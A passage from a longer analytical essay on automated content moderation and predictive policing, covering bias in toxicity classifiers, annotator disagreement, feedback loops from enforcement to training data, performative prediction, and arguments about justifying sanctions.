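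Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced and offers no direct help with migration. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have advised their users to switch to general language models. After the closure, nobody will be able to check a past score by running the model again. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but these leave out most of the comments that websites held or rejected because of a score.

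### Prejudice in the model and prejudice in the labels

Soon after the launch, users noticed that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mentioned certain groups. Jigsaw's own researchers found this with the sentence "I am a gay man". AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported that Perspective gave a 32% probability of toxicity to a sentence in which "a Black woman" agrees with the previous comment, and 3% to the same sentence with "a French man".

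These look like ordinary prediction errors. Few raters would call either sentence toxic, but words such as "gay" and "black" often appeared in abusive comments in the training data, so the model learned to associate them with abuse. To correct this, Jigsaw added harmless text containing such words, taken from Wikipedia articles, until the words were no more common in toxic examples than in the data overall. This worked well for the terms Jigsaw had chosen, initially a list of 51, according to Rieder and Skop, but it does not settle who chooses the terms.

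Dialect is a harder problem because the labels themselves are in doubt. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that in several widely used datasets, tweets with features of African American English were more likely to carry labels such as "offensive". Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. In an experiment, annotators who were told a tweet's probable dialect were significantly less likely than those who weren't to call tweets in African American English offensive.

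A model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would accurately predict what annotators think when they read a tweet without knowing who is speaking or to whom. But the experiment suggests that many annotators would withdraw the judgment if they knew more, so a platform that deleted the tweets would be enforcing disapproval that the annotators might not stand by. The people the tweets were written for may never have disapproved. Better training can remove the mistake about "I am a gay man", but to fix the problem with dialect, the developer has to ask different people or give annotators more context.

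Context also matters for friendly swearing, which easily crosses the threshold, according to a warning in the settings of Discourse's Perspective plugin. In other cases the scores are too low. In a test cited by Hartmann and colleagues, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. EFF, a digital rights organisation, describes similar problems across the industry. It cites a 2025 report which found that datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili were labelled inaccurately, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke them. Speakers of these languages can therefore be exposed to both more abuse and more wrongful removals.

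### Accuracy when people disagree

Developers usually test a toxicity model against one label per comment, such as the majority view of its annotators. The resulting accuracy score doesn't show how many annotators chose a different label from the model's. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every comment in a test and the model always matches the majority, its measured accuracy is 100%, even though its labels differ from 30% of the individual judgments.

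*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared models' output with individual annotators' answers instead of the majority label. It first estimated each annotator's settled answer, so that slips and changes of mind wouldn't count as disagreement. On a toxicity task, ROC AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that people disagreed in some way on 85% of comments, including on whether they would be comfortable seeing them on any platform.

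The two figures measure the model against different standards, so neither is its "real" accuracy. If a platform's rule forbids whatever most users consider toxic, the majority label is the right standard and 0.95 is the relevant result. If the platform wants to tell users that it removes what *they* would find toxic, 0.73 is closer to what they will experience. No model that gives everyone the same answer could reach 1.0 on the second standard. Letting readers set their own thresholds, as Tune did, avoids part of this problem, but the platform can then only hide comments from some readers, because deleting a comment removes it for everyone.

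### Learning from past removals

Instead of asking annotators, developers can train a model on moderators' past decisions. Perspective included models of this kind. The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments dating back to 2007, and one resulting model estimates how likely a comment is to be rejected. Other news outlets used it to promote high-quality discussion, and so adopted some of the Times's standards. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the Times, told Rieder and Skop that the moderators' tags were too coarse for the purpose. Most of the rejected comments were simply tagged "inflammatory".

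*The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) studied moderation on Reddit, a site made up of more than a million communities called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. The researchers recorded comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Over ten months in 2016 and 2017, they collected 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier on its removed comments and an equal number that had stayed up. The classifiers' average F1 score was 71.4%.

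The researchers then gave every removed comment to all 100 classifiers, each of which predicted whether its own subreddit's moderators would have removed the comment if it had been posted there. A follow-up, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019), describes how they selected the comments that at least 85 classifiers predicted moderators would remove. Software sorted these into ten topics, and three people read ten comments from each topic and named the norm being broken. This produced eight "macro norms" that apply across most of Reddit, including norms against racist or homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks and pornographic links. Other norms were local. For example, moderators on r/AskScience removed explanations that relied on high school science, and moderators in some groups of subreddits removed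 comments that only said thank you.

Agreement between 85 classifiers doesn't show that the 85 communities would agree. Most of the moderators never saw the comments, and classifiers of the same design can make the same mistake, such as reacting to a swear word regardless of context. Still, the list is believable, and a new forum could reasonably start from most of it.

One of the eight macro norms, "abusing and criticizing moderators", shows most clearly what a model learns from past removals. Removals record moderators' decisions, and moderators have an interest in removing complaints about themselves that members might have wanted to keep. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call this norm problematic, but a tool trained on the data would enforce it along with the rest. Another norm concerned opposing views about Donald Trump, with moderators removing support in some subreddits and criticism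 in others.

The data also don't record why a comment was removed, and they don't always show whether a person removed it. Many subreddits use AutoModerator, a bot that can remove comments containing forbidden words. The researchers discarded the bot's own messages but kept comments that it had removed, so some of the "moderator decisions" used for their classifiers were made by an older, cruder program. MIT Technology Review gives an example from 2016, when word filters caught posts about Trump's remark on grabbing women because the posts quoted it.

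Comments that stayed up are an even less reliable guide. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated that 6.25% of comments on large subreddits in 2016 broke widely shared norms, and that moderators removed only one in twenty of these. About 6% of the remaining comments would therefore have been violations, and a classifier trained on a random sample of the remaining comments would have learned to treat those violations as acceptable. In 2020–21, moderators removed about one in ten violations. They were most likely to act on pornography and bigotry and least likely to act on misogyny, vulgarity and inflammatory political comments, so a model trained on their removals would tend to miss the same kinds of violations.

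Removing acceptable comments may be the more serious error for people who post. Most comments that stay up have never been reviewed, and they tend to be bland. Samory (2021), in *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, studied 49 subreddits with public moderation logs, which show the comments that moderators reviewed and approved. These were often sarcastic, profane or angry, and they resembled removed comments more than unreviewed ones. Tools trained to tell removed comments from unreviewed ones would have removed more than half of what the moderators approved. Subreddits that publish their logs may be unusually tolerant, and approved comments are by definition the hard cases. But a moderation tool most needs to be right about hard cases, and training data made up of removed and unreviewed comments leaves out the ones moderators approved.

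### Crossmod

Chandrasekharan and others built the Reddit classifiers into a tool for moderators, described in *Crossmod* (2019). They first interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits about the limits of their existing software. Crossmod combines the predictions of many subreddits' classifiers, so a community with few past removals can use predictions based on other communities' decisions. The researchers tested it in a controlled simulation of live conversations from two subreddits with more than 10 million subscribers. It was 86% accurate at detecting comments that moderators would remove. Moderators who reviewed the flagged comments said they would have removed 95.3% of them, but nearly all of those comments were still online.

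This is good evidence for the defender, because Crossmod found comments that volunteer moderators had missed but wanted to remove. It doesn't contradict Samory's result, because Crossmod reviewed ordinary traffic, where many violations are obvious, whereas Samory studied comments that moderators had hesitated over. It also doesn't show that the subreddits' members would have agreed with the moderators. The moderators may have been more willing to condemn a comment because the tool had flagged it.

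### Language models that read the rules

A general language model can apply a rule written in ordinary English without learning from past removals. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) summarises an early test of GPT-3.5 on 95 Reddit communities, in which the model's performance varied a great deal with the rules and the context.

*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared large language models with much smaller ones further trained on each subreddit's removals. The study used 10,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits, half of them removed by moderators, and gave each model the comment, the one before it and the subreddit's rules. GPT-4o matched the moderators' decisions 65.8% of the time, while the smaller models matched them 72.5% to 77.9% of the time. The large models missed more of the removed comments, but the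 comments they flagged were more often ones that moderators had removed. On r/askscience, the large models' accuracy averaged 53.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, but better models wouldn't necessarily close this gap. The "correct" answers were removals from 2016 and 2017, while the rules came from a later query to Reddit and may have changed in between. Moderators also didn't always follow their own rules, so a model that applied the rules perfectly would still lose points. On the subreddit r/changemyview, people who change someone's mind receive awards called deltas, and one rule forbids misusing them. The small models removed several comments such as "then delta this man" that moderators had left up. Zhan and colleagues concluded that the models were right and that the moderators had probably missed the comments, but the test counted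 these removals as errors.

An operator therefore has to decide whether it wants a model that follows the written rules or imitates its moderators. Following the rules helps with premise 1, because the operator claims only that a comment breaks a rule and no longer claims to know what people think. The model should then be tested on people's verdicts on whether comments break the rule, because labels for individual features tend to produce too many violations. Open models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma apply a written policy supplied in the prompt.

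Hartmann and colleagues object that this lets whoever writes the prompt define harmful content, and that operators track changes to prompts no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to its model. The second problem is easy to fix, since an operator can publish each version of the prompt with its date. The first is no worse than with an ordinary rulebook, whose author also defines what is harmful. But someone still has to decide what counts as hostile under a rule against "hostile" comments. If the model does this by predicting what most people would say, the operator is again enforcing predicted opinion, without a named population or a poll to check it against.

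In much of the recent research, a person stays in charge. *MoMoE* (2025), which combines several moderation models, argues that such systems should support human moderators and give reasons that the moderators can check. *Venire* (2024) uses records of past decisions to predict which cases a subreddit's moderators would disagree about, and sends those cases to several moderators instead of one. This is a more modest use of prediction than deleting a message, because an error wastes some of the moderators' time or leaves a hard case with a single moderator, as would have happened without the system.

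### Errors, and the cost of doing nothing

Large platforms remove content automatically, and Meta has given a rough estimate of its mistakes. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, a statement from January 2025, the company wrote that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what people posted, and that one or two in every ten of these actions may have been mistakes. Meta was announcing looser rules at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise over-enforcement. It also judged mistakes by its own policies, so the estimate doesn't cover removals that followed a policy most users would reject.

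Figures on appeals are harder to interpret than they look. Suppose a platform makes a million removals, of which 150,000 are wrong, and 20,000 people appeal and 10,000 of them win. The platform can report that it reversed 1% of its removals, and a critic can report that half of all appeals succeeded. Neither number is close to the true error rate of 15%, because most people don't appeal and those who do are not a random sample. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file their reasons for each removal in a public database and to say whether they used automation. This makes it possible to count automated decisions, but the entries are the platforms' own accounts and don't show which decisions were right. (Whether users have a right to appeal is a matter of authority.)

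A defender of automated moderation can reply that an error rate means little without a comparison. Moderators removed about 17.4 million posts on Reddit between March and October 2018, roughly 22% of all submissions. Google's *When computers learn to swear* reports that in 2017 the New York Times could allow comments on only about 10% of its articles because its staff had to review so many comments. Readers could not comment at all on the rest, which restricted speech more than a filter would have. Hartmann and colleagues note that platforms have cut their moderation staff since 2024, so the realistic alternative to a flawed model may now be no moderation.

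Human moderation also harms the moderators. Rieder and Skop cite research on the serious psychological harm that moderators risk from reading abuse all day. ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, interviewed volunteers who run Jewish subreddits. The volunteers spend so much time dealing with abuse that they can't take part in the communities they joined. Some of the work comes from people who report old comments to waste their time. Software that handled the obvious cases would spare them much of this.

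Leaving abuse up also discourages people from posting. In a Pew Research Center survey that Jigsaw cited when it launched Perspective, 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. A platform that deletes nothing in order to protect speech will still lose some of what these people would have written, and an appeals process cannot restore comments that were never posted.

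These are strong reasons to use models in moderation, but they support some uses more than others. Sorting the moderation queue, warning an author and letting readers filter what they see all reduce the volume of abuse or moderators' workload, and errors do little harm. Automatic removal is easiest to defend for explicit threats and slurs, where people mostly agree and delay is harmful, and hardest for the sarcastic or angry comments in Samory's study, where the model is least reliable and even experienced moderators have to think.

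### Choosing whose judgments count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to handle disagreement openly. It trains a model to predict how each individual annotator would respond to a comment, rather than training on majority labels. The operator then specifies a jury, for example twelve people of whom half are women and a third are Black. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their verdicts and combines them. The operator can see how the predicted jurors split and how a different jury would have decided. Juries designed by content moderation practitioners changed 14% of the model's classifications.

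The makeup of the jury can decide whether a message is deleted. Suppose that 90% of the people in a group targeted by a message would call it unacceptable, but only 50% of everyone else would. If one in twelve jurors belongs to the targeted group, the same share as among users, predicted disapproval is about 53%. If half the jurors do, it is 70%. With a deletion threshold of 60%, the system would delete the message only with the second jury.

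Every toxicity model has a jury of this kind, usually whichever crowd workers were available, so making the choice explicit is an improvement. An explicit choice would have helped with dialect, for example, because an operator could have asked for jurors who speak African American English. But the model needs enough annotators from each group to learn from, and the groups a platform most needs to hear from may be small. Unlike real jurors, predicted jurors also can't discuss the case, ask what the author meant or change their minds.

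The operator still chooses the jury, meaning the people whose judgments the model predicts. A forum could fill it with targets of abuse, people who are never offended, or supporters of the forum's owner, and the software would work equally well with any of them. A platform could let its users vote on the jury's composition, or publish it and invite objections. In either case, the platform would have to explain why the jurors' disapproval should bind someone who disagrees with them.

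## Predictive policing and the feedback from enforcement to data

A platform that trains a model on past removals trains it partly on the platform's own earlier decisions. Police forces have used forecasting software with the same weakness for more than a decade, and researchers have studied it in simulations, field trials and audits. Their results are relevant to the second half of premise 5, that predictions accurate before deployment stay accurate once people act on them.

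Policing software predicts recorded crime, meaning the incidents that victims report and officers come across, rather than moral opinion. Nobody can fully check its forecasts because nobody has a full list of the crimes that took place, whereas an operator who doubts a prediction of 70% disapproval can run a poll. A moral prediction model trained on regular, independent surveys therefore avoids much of this problem. A model trained on moderators' removals doesn't, because a removal, like an arrest, is recorded only if somebody was looking. The policing studies also help show how people use predictions, which matters for both kinds of model.

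Place-based systems forecast where crime will occur, and police usually respond by patrolling there. Person-based systems score individuals on their risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one, and police may visit, watch or question the people with high scores. A wrong forecast wastes a patrol and exposes whoever is there to extra police attention, while a wrong score affects one named person for as long as the police use it.

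### How records can reinforce themselves

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more records, where it logs 5 incidents, as it would have in the other district. After 10 days the records are 110 and 40, and the first district's share has risen from 60% to 73%. After 100 days they are 560 and 40, and its share is 93%. The patrol found crime in the first district every day, as forecast, but the police never learned that the two districts have equal crime because they didn't patrol the second.

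In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled a gentler rule, under which police choose a district at random in proportion to its crime records. Two districts are represented by 60 red balls and 40 black balls in an urn. The police draw a ball, put it back and visit the district of that colour. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When crime rates are equal, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from Beta(60, 40), a probability distribution that depends only on the starting numbers. The share averages 60% and has a 95% chance of falling between about 50% and 69%. Under this rule the original imbalance doesn't grow on average, but more patrolling doesn't correct it either.

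Feedback from enforcement to data turns a small real difference in crime between districts into a large difference in patrols. If a patrol finds crime on 10% of its visits to one district and 11% of its visits to the other, the second district's share of patrols tends towards 100%, although a share proportional to its crime would be about 52%.

Reports from the public weaken the feedback loop because people also report crimes in districts without patrols. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for patrol allocation when the data include both public reports and crimes discovered by patrols. If both sources count equally and reflect the true crime rates, the second district gets 53.6% of patrols instead of the correct 52.4%, a small error. The error is larger when crime rates differ more. With the researchers' estimates for two areas of Oakland, California, the formula gives the area with more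 crime 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%. But when they simulated PredPol, a widely used commercial system, its allocations remained vulnerable to runaway feedback even with many public reports.

They also propose a correction. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the system discards 90% of the incidents officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. This cancels the difference in attention (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9), and in simulations it brought the forecasts back to roughly the true rates. It can't help in the example with 60 and 40 records, because the patrol never visits the second district and so discovers no incidents there to reweight. The police would first have to send some patrols there at random. The correction may also fail if officers discover crime more easily in some districts than in others.

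A platform can do the equivalent of a random patrol by having people judge a random sample of all messages, including those the model would not flag. That sample would also show how common violations are.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for feedback using real police records. They needed an estimate of crime that didn't come from the police, so they chose illegal drug use, which the United States measures in a national health survey. They combined the 2011 survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics, and estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

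The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Its forecasts would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. In another simulation, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these extra incidents to the records. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already picked.

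The 20% was an assumption, and the news organisation The Markup (2021) notes that the study didn't use forecasts that any police force had received. A common objection is that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a group that analyses data on human rights abuses, Lum replied that drugs were a test case because police records could be compared with a health survey. The police records also included reports that hadn't led to an arrest. Lum believes any records will be uneven because both police attention and people's willingness to call the police vary between neighbourhoods.

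The objection still has some force. Drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police, so records of it depend heavily on where officers look. Burglary victims often call, which should make the feedback much weaker, according to Ensign and colleagues' analysis. Content moderation could resemble either case. Users can report a message they find offensive, but if a message is deleted before other users see it, they can't report that it was harmless.

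### The field trial in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence in favour of predictive policing comes from crimes that victims report. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues tested an algorithm on burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately marked twenty boxes, each 150 metres square, on a map for each shift. Officers then received one of the two maps at random, without knowing that there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days. In separate tests of accuracy in Los Angeles and Kent, England, the algorithm's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes.

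The researchers estimate that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%, while the estimated effect of the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The 7.4% comes from a regression in which days with more patrol time in the algorithm's boxes had less crime, not from a direct comparison of the algorithm's days with the analysts'. The researchers did not randomise patrol time. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare, so low crime could have led to more patrolling. In the Foothill division, where officers used each kind of map on 62 days, there were 346 crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's.

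The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* also cautions that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, and that a randomised trial of a different place-based model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

Acting on a forecast can also make it look less accurate. In the Southwest division, 4.7% of crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes on days when officers didn't see the boxes, and 3.9% did on days when officers saw them. Mohler and colleagues expected this, because patrols should prevent some of the crimes in the boxes. These percentages represent 46 and 38 crimes, so the difference could easily be chance. But when violations decline where a model predicted them, no operator can tell from the records alone whether the prediction was wrong or the enforcement worked.

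In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the same trial to check for racial bias. Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled when officers had the algorithm's map, and in Southwest they rose from 102 to 208. But those boxes also contained more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. Total arrests across each division hardly changed. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between days when officers had the algorithm's map and days when they didn't.

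These results count against the idea that any such system must produce a spiral of biased arrests. They don't show that the arrests were fair, because the comparison was with the analysts' maps, and both sets of arrests could have been equally biased. People in the algorithm's boxes also experienced more of the policing. Arrests of Black people in Southwest's boxes rose from 71 to 158. The algorithm also tended to return to the same places. In that division, 62% of its boxes were still on the map a month later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. Lasting differences in burglary rates could explain this persistence without any feedback.

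Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to systems that use reported crime. They think "pessimism may be warranted" for systems that rely on arrests, or on offences that police have discretion to pursue. A model trained on moderators' removals similarly relies on enforcement decisions.

### Forecasts that police ignored, and a list that they repurposed

The police department in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought crime forecasts from PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. In 2018, officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said those visits were coincidental. This gave a rare chance to test such forecasts without patrols affecting the result. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that fewer than 100 of the 23,631 forecasts for unpatrolled locations matched a reported crime of the predicted type,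 a success rate below half a percent.

That percentage makes the software look worse than it was. Geolitica, which closed at the end of 2023, made about 80 forecasts a day in a city with roughly one relevant reported crime a day, so most forecasts would have failed even if the software had predicted every crime. A more useful figure is the share of relevant crimes it predicted, which was 34 of 336, or 10%, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). In a Los Angeles trial that the algorithm's supporters cite as a success, only 4.2% of crimes happened inside its boxes while officers were patrolling them. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the boxes, crimes and number of forecasts differed, but in both cities about 90% or more of the crimes happened outside the forecasts.

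In March 2013, Chicago police put 426 people on a Strategic Subject List, using a model that estimated each person's risk of being killed. The model counted how many people arrested with that person were later murdered, and how many murder victims had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees. Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the list, had no violent record, but a police commander visited him and warned him not to commit further crimes, according to Lum and Isaac.

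Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the list for the research organisation RAND. In the year after the list was drawn up, Chicago had 405 homicides, and 3 of the victims were on the list. Compared with unlisted people who had similar risk scores and criminal records, listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The arrest estimate rests on only 9 arrests among listed people and 5 in the comparison group.

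District commanders had received almost no guidance on what to do with the list, and most told their officers to contact the people on it. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers also looked through the list for suspects, although the model was built to identify likely victims. This may have solved some crimes, since people at risk of being shot are sometimes also at risk of shooting someone. But whenever the police arrested several people together, they also created new links of the kind the model counted. The study didn't measure whether this raised anyone's later score.

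The model improved, and its developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. The other 71% were false positives, which Saunders and colleagues point out do little harm if the response is benign and inexpensive, but can be a huge problem if it is invasive. An offer of counselling could be worthwhile at that error rate, while constant police attention would be much harder to defend. Upturn (2017), which studies technology and civil rights, found that the list included 127,513 people who had never been arrested or shot, about 90,000 of whom were rated as high risk. According to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* dataset, the programme ended in 2019.

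### The European ban and British plans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The European Commission's guidelines from the same month treat place-based forecasts as generally outside the ban. Because of the word "solely", a police force that combines a profile with evidence of actual criminal conduct may not be breaking the law.

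The Act's recitals base the ban on the presumption of innocence, which requires authorities to judge people on what they have actually done. A controller that deletes a message can meet this requirement, because the author did write the message. A platform that restricted users because they resembled past rule-breakers would violate it, even though the ban on crime prediction wouldn't apply to the platform.

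The British government is expanding the use of such tools. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 police forces had used place-based systems and 11 had used person-based ones, and called for a ban on both. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed a Ministry of Justice project, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, that used official records to study who was at risk of killing someone. The ministry said it was only research. In August 2025 the government announced plans for an AI map that would forecast crime across England and Wales by 2030, and in January 2026 it announced a national centre for AI in policing. The map's risk of feedback will depend largely on its inputs. It would resemble the Los Angeles system if it used burglaries reported by victims, and the Oakland simulation if it used records of stops and drug searches.

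### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it supports decisions that may influence the outcome it is meant to predict. This influence is sometimes desirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that a patient will develop a condition in order to prevent it.

Let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the data that the world produces once an operator deploys the model. The loss ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) measures how wrong the model is about a case *Z*. Its performative risk is its average loss on the data that result from its own use:

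Risk(*θ*) = E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*)</sub> [ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)]

Operators usually deal with changing data by retraining. They collect data under the current model *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> and choose the next model to fit them as well as possible:

*θ*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = argmin<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*<sub>*i*</sub>)</sub> [ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)]

A stable point is a model that repeated retraining leaves unchanged because it already fits the data its own deployment produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point under certain conditions. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains that a stable point can have a higher risk, so an operator whose model has stopped changing may still not have the most accurate one.

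A more serious problem is that a stable model can predict recorded incidents without error and still be wrong about crime. In the example of the two districts, suppose the model forecasts the first district's share of tomorrow's recorded incidents, and the police patrol whichever district has the higher forecast. If the model forecasts 100%, the patrol goes to the first district, every new record comes from there, and retraining gives 100% again. A forecast of 0% is stable in the same way. Both forecasts predict the records perfectly, so both are optimal as well as stable. But the districts have equal crime, so the first district's true share is 50%.

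The mathematics is sound, but it covers only how well predictions match the data that deployment produces, not how accurately those data reflect what happened. A platform whose model reproduces 95% of each month's removals could have the same problem. If moderators mostly review what the model flags and mostly agree with it, the high score shows only that the model and moderators have settled into a pattern of agreement, not that the messages broke the rules or that users objected to them.

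### When enforcement changes moral opinion

Independent surveys would break this loop, but enforcement can also change who answers them. Suppose a platform with 1,000 users deletes jokes about religion because 55% of its users find them unacceptable, and a fifth of the other users leave each year because of the deletions. After one year, 550 of the remaining 910 users disapprove, or 60%. After two years, 550 of the remaining 838 do, or 66%, although nobody has changed their mind. A poll of current users would confirm the model's prediction every time, so premise 1 would remain true. But the platform couldn't cite the growing disapproval as evidence for its rule, because the rule caused it.

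Other dissenters may stay but keep quiet. A model trained on posts would then underestimate disagreement, though an anonymous survey could still detect it. Keeping users' beliefs about each other accurate is harder, because users learn what others accept partly from what they see. A platform that deletes a kind of message also removes evidence that some people don't object to it.

Experiments show that people sometimes enforce norms they don't believe in. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), Willer, Kuwabara and Macy had participants evaluate wines in one experiment and an academic text in another, under social pressure to agree with a group. Participants who had given in to the pressure then publicly criticised a lone dissenter. A third experiment found that observers took such criticism as a sign of genuine belief. A model trained on public criticism could similarly predict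 strong support for a norm that many of its enforcers privately reject.

Norms can also survive because people don't know that others have stopped believing in them. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true level of support, those men became more willing to help their wives look for jobs.

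This result suggests a use for moral prediction other than enforcement. An operator could publish accurate predictions of private opinion, which might weaken a norm that few people still support. A controller that deleted the dissenting messages might strengthen it. The effect could also depend on the survey question, because the Saudi men would have given their mistaken view of others if asked "What do most people think?" and their own support if asked "What do you think?"

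The idea that automated enforcement makes outdated norms last longer is still a conjecture. Neither study involved software, and people may feel less pressure from an automated deletion than from their peers. Enforcement can also provoke opposition by drawing attention to a norm. A platform could test the conjecture by suspending enforcement of a minor norm in randomly chosen communities, then privately asking members what they think and what they believe others think. The result might depend on how strict the model was initially, and several language models predict more sanctions than people expect.

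Old data can delay change even if nobody's beliefs respond to enforcement. A model trained on a 2021 survey will enforce the opinions of 2021 until someone retrains it. A general language model has the same problem, because it learns from past text on platforms that had already deleted some of the disagreement. It may also learn from text that earlier models generated. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a result that retraining on generated text stabilizes if that text makes up a small enough part of the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated training on generated text reduced the original variety. If unusual moral views disappeared in this way, a model would overestimate how much people agree, though these studies didn't test moral views.

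### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that problems like these do not come only from careless design. They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict something about an individual's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Courts do this when they use a risk score to decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. Developers promise that such systems will be accurate, fair and efficient. The researchers examined eight of them and concluded that the same objections applied to all eight and that redesign would not easily answer them.

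Wang and colleagues first object that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Knowing that a defendant is likely to miss a court date doesn't tell a judge whether jail would be better than a reminder and a bus ticket. The data also tend to measure something other than what the decision-maker cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes. They tend to come from people or circumstances that differ from those the system is used on. Social outcomes are hard to predict with any method. Error rates differ between groups, and adjusting the algorithm can't fully fix this. People change their behaviour to get better scores. Finally, giving people a proper chance to contest decisions takes staff and time, which uses up the savings that justified the system. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

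A controller that deletes messages falls outside their definition because it predicts how people would judge an act that has already happened. A system that suspended users for violations they were expected to commit would fall within it. The objection about the limits of prediction also applies less to moral opinion. Strimling and colleagues found that language models predict average ratings of everyday behaviour very accurately, and nobody has forecast individual crimes nearly as well. Most of the other objections do apply to the platform. Its model measures disapproval, although the decision requires support for deletion. The model may also make more mistakes about some dialects than others, and users can reword their messages to avoid it.

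Defenders can reply that human decisions have most of the same faults. The analysts in Los Angeles correctly predicted fewer crimes than the algorithm, and moderators disagree with each other. This is a good reply to anyone who compares software with a perfect judge, but it doesn't fully answer Wang and colleagues, because a model can predict better than a person without improving decisions. In Foothill, the algorithm's boxes captured twice as many crimes as the analyst's, yet the number of crimes in the division was practically the same with either.

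Another reply is that an operator can fix many of the faults with independent surveys, random audits and milder sanctions. These would help, but they cost money, and the operator should include that cost when it claims that automation is cheaper. The comparison should also account for appeals. Reviewing only the removals that people appeal takes far less work than reviewing every one, partly because many people who were wrongly sanctioned never appeal.

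Requiring developers to prove a system harmless may be too strict if doing nothing also causes harm, as it does when a platform leaves threats online. It would be more reasonable to require them to test the system, together with the sanction, against a realistic alternative. The Los Angeles researchers tried to do this when they randomised the maps. A platform could leave up a random sample of messages flagged as mild insults and measure the effects on the people who sent them, their targets and other users, though it could not justify doing the same with credible threats.

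## When shared moral opinion justifies coercion

Suppose the platform has asked its users directly, and 70% of them want the message deleted. Premise 3, that a widely supported sanction is justified, would still need defending, because a survey can't show how much weight its results should carry. Philosophers and judges have mostly debated this premise in the context of criminal law. Deleting a message may need less justification than criminal punishment, but the operator still has to give a reason.

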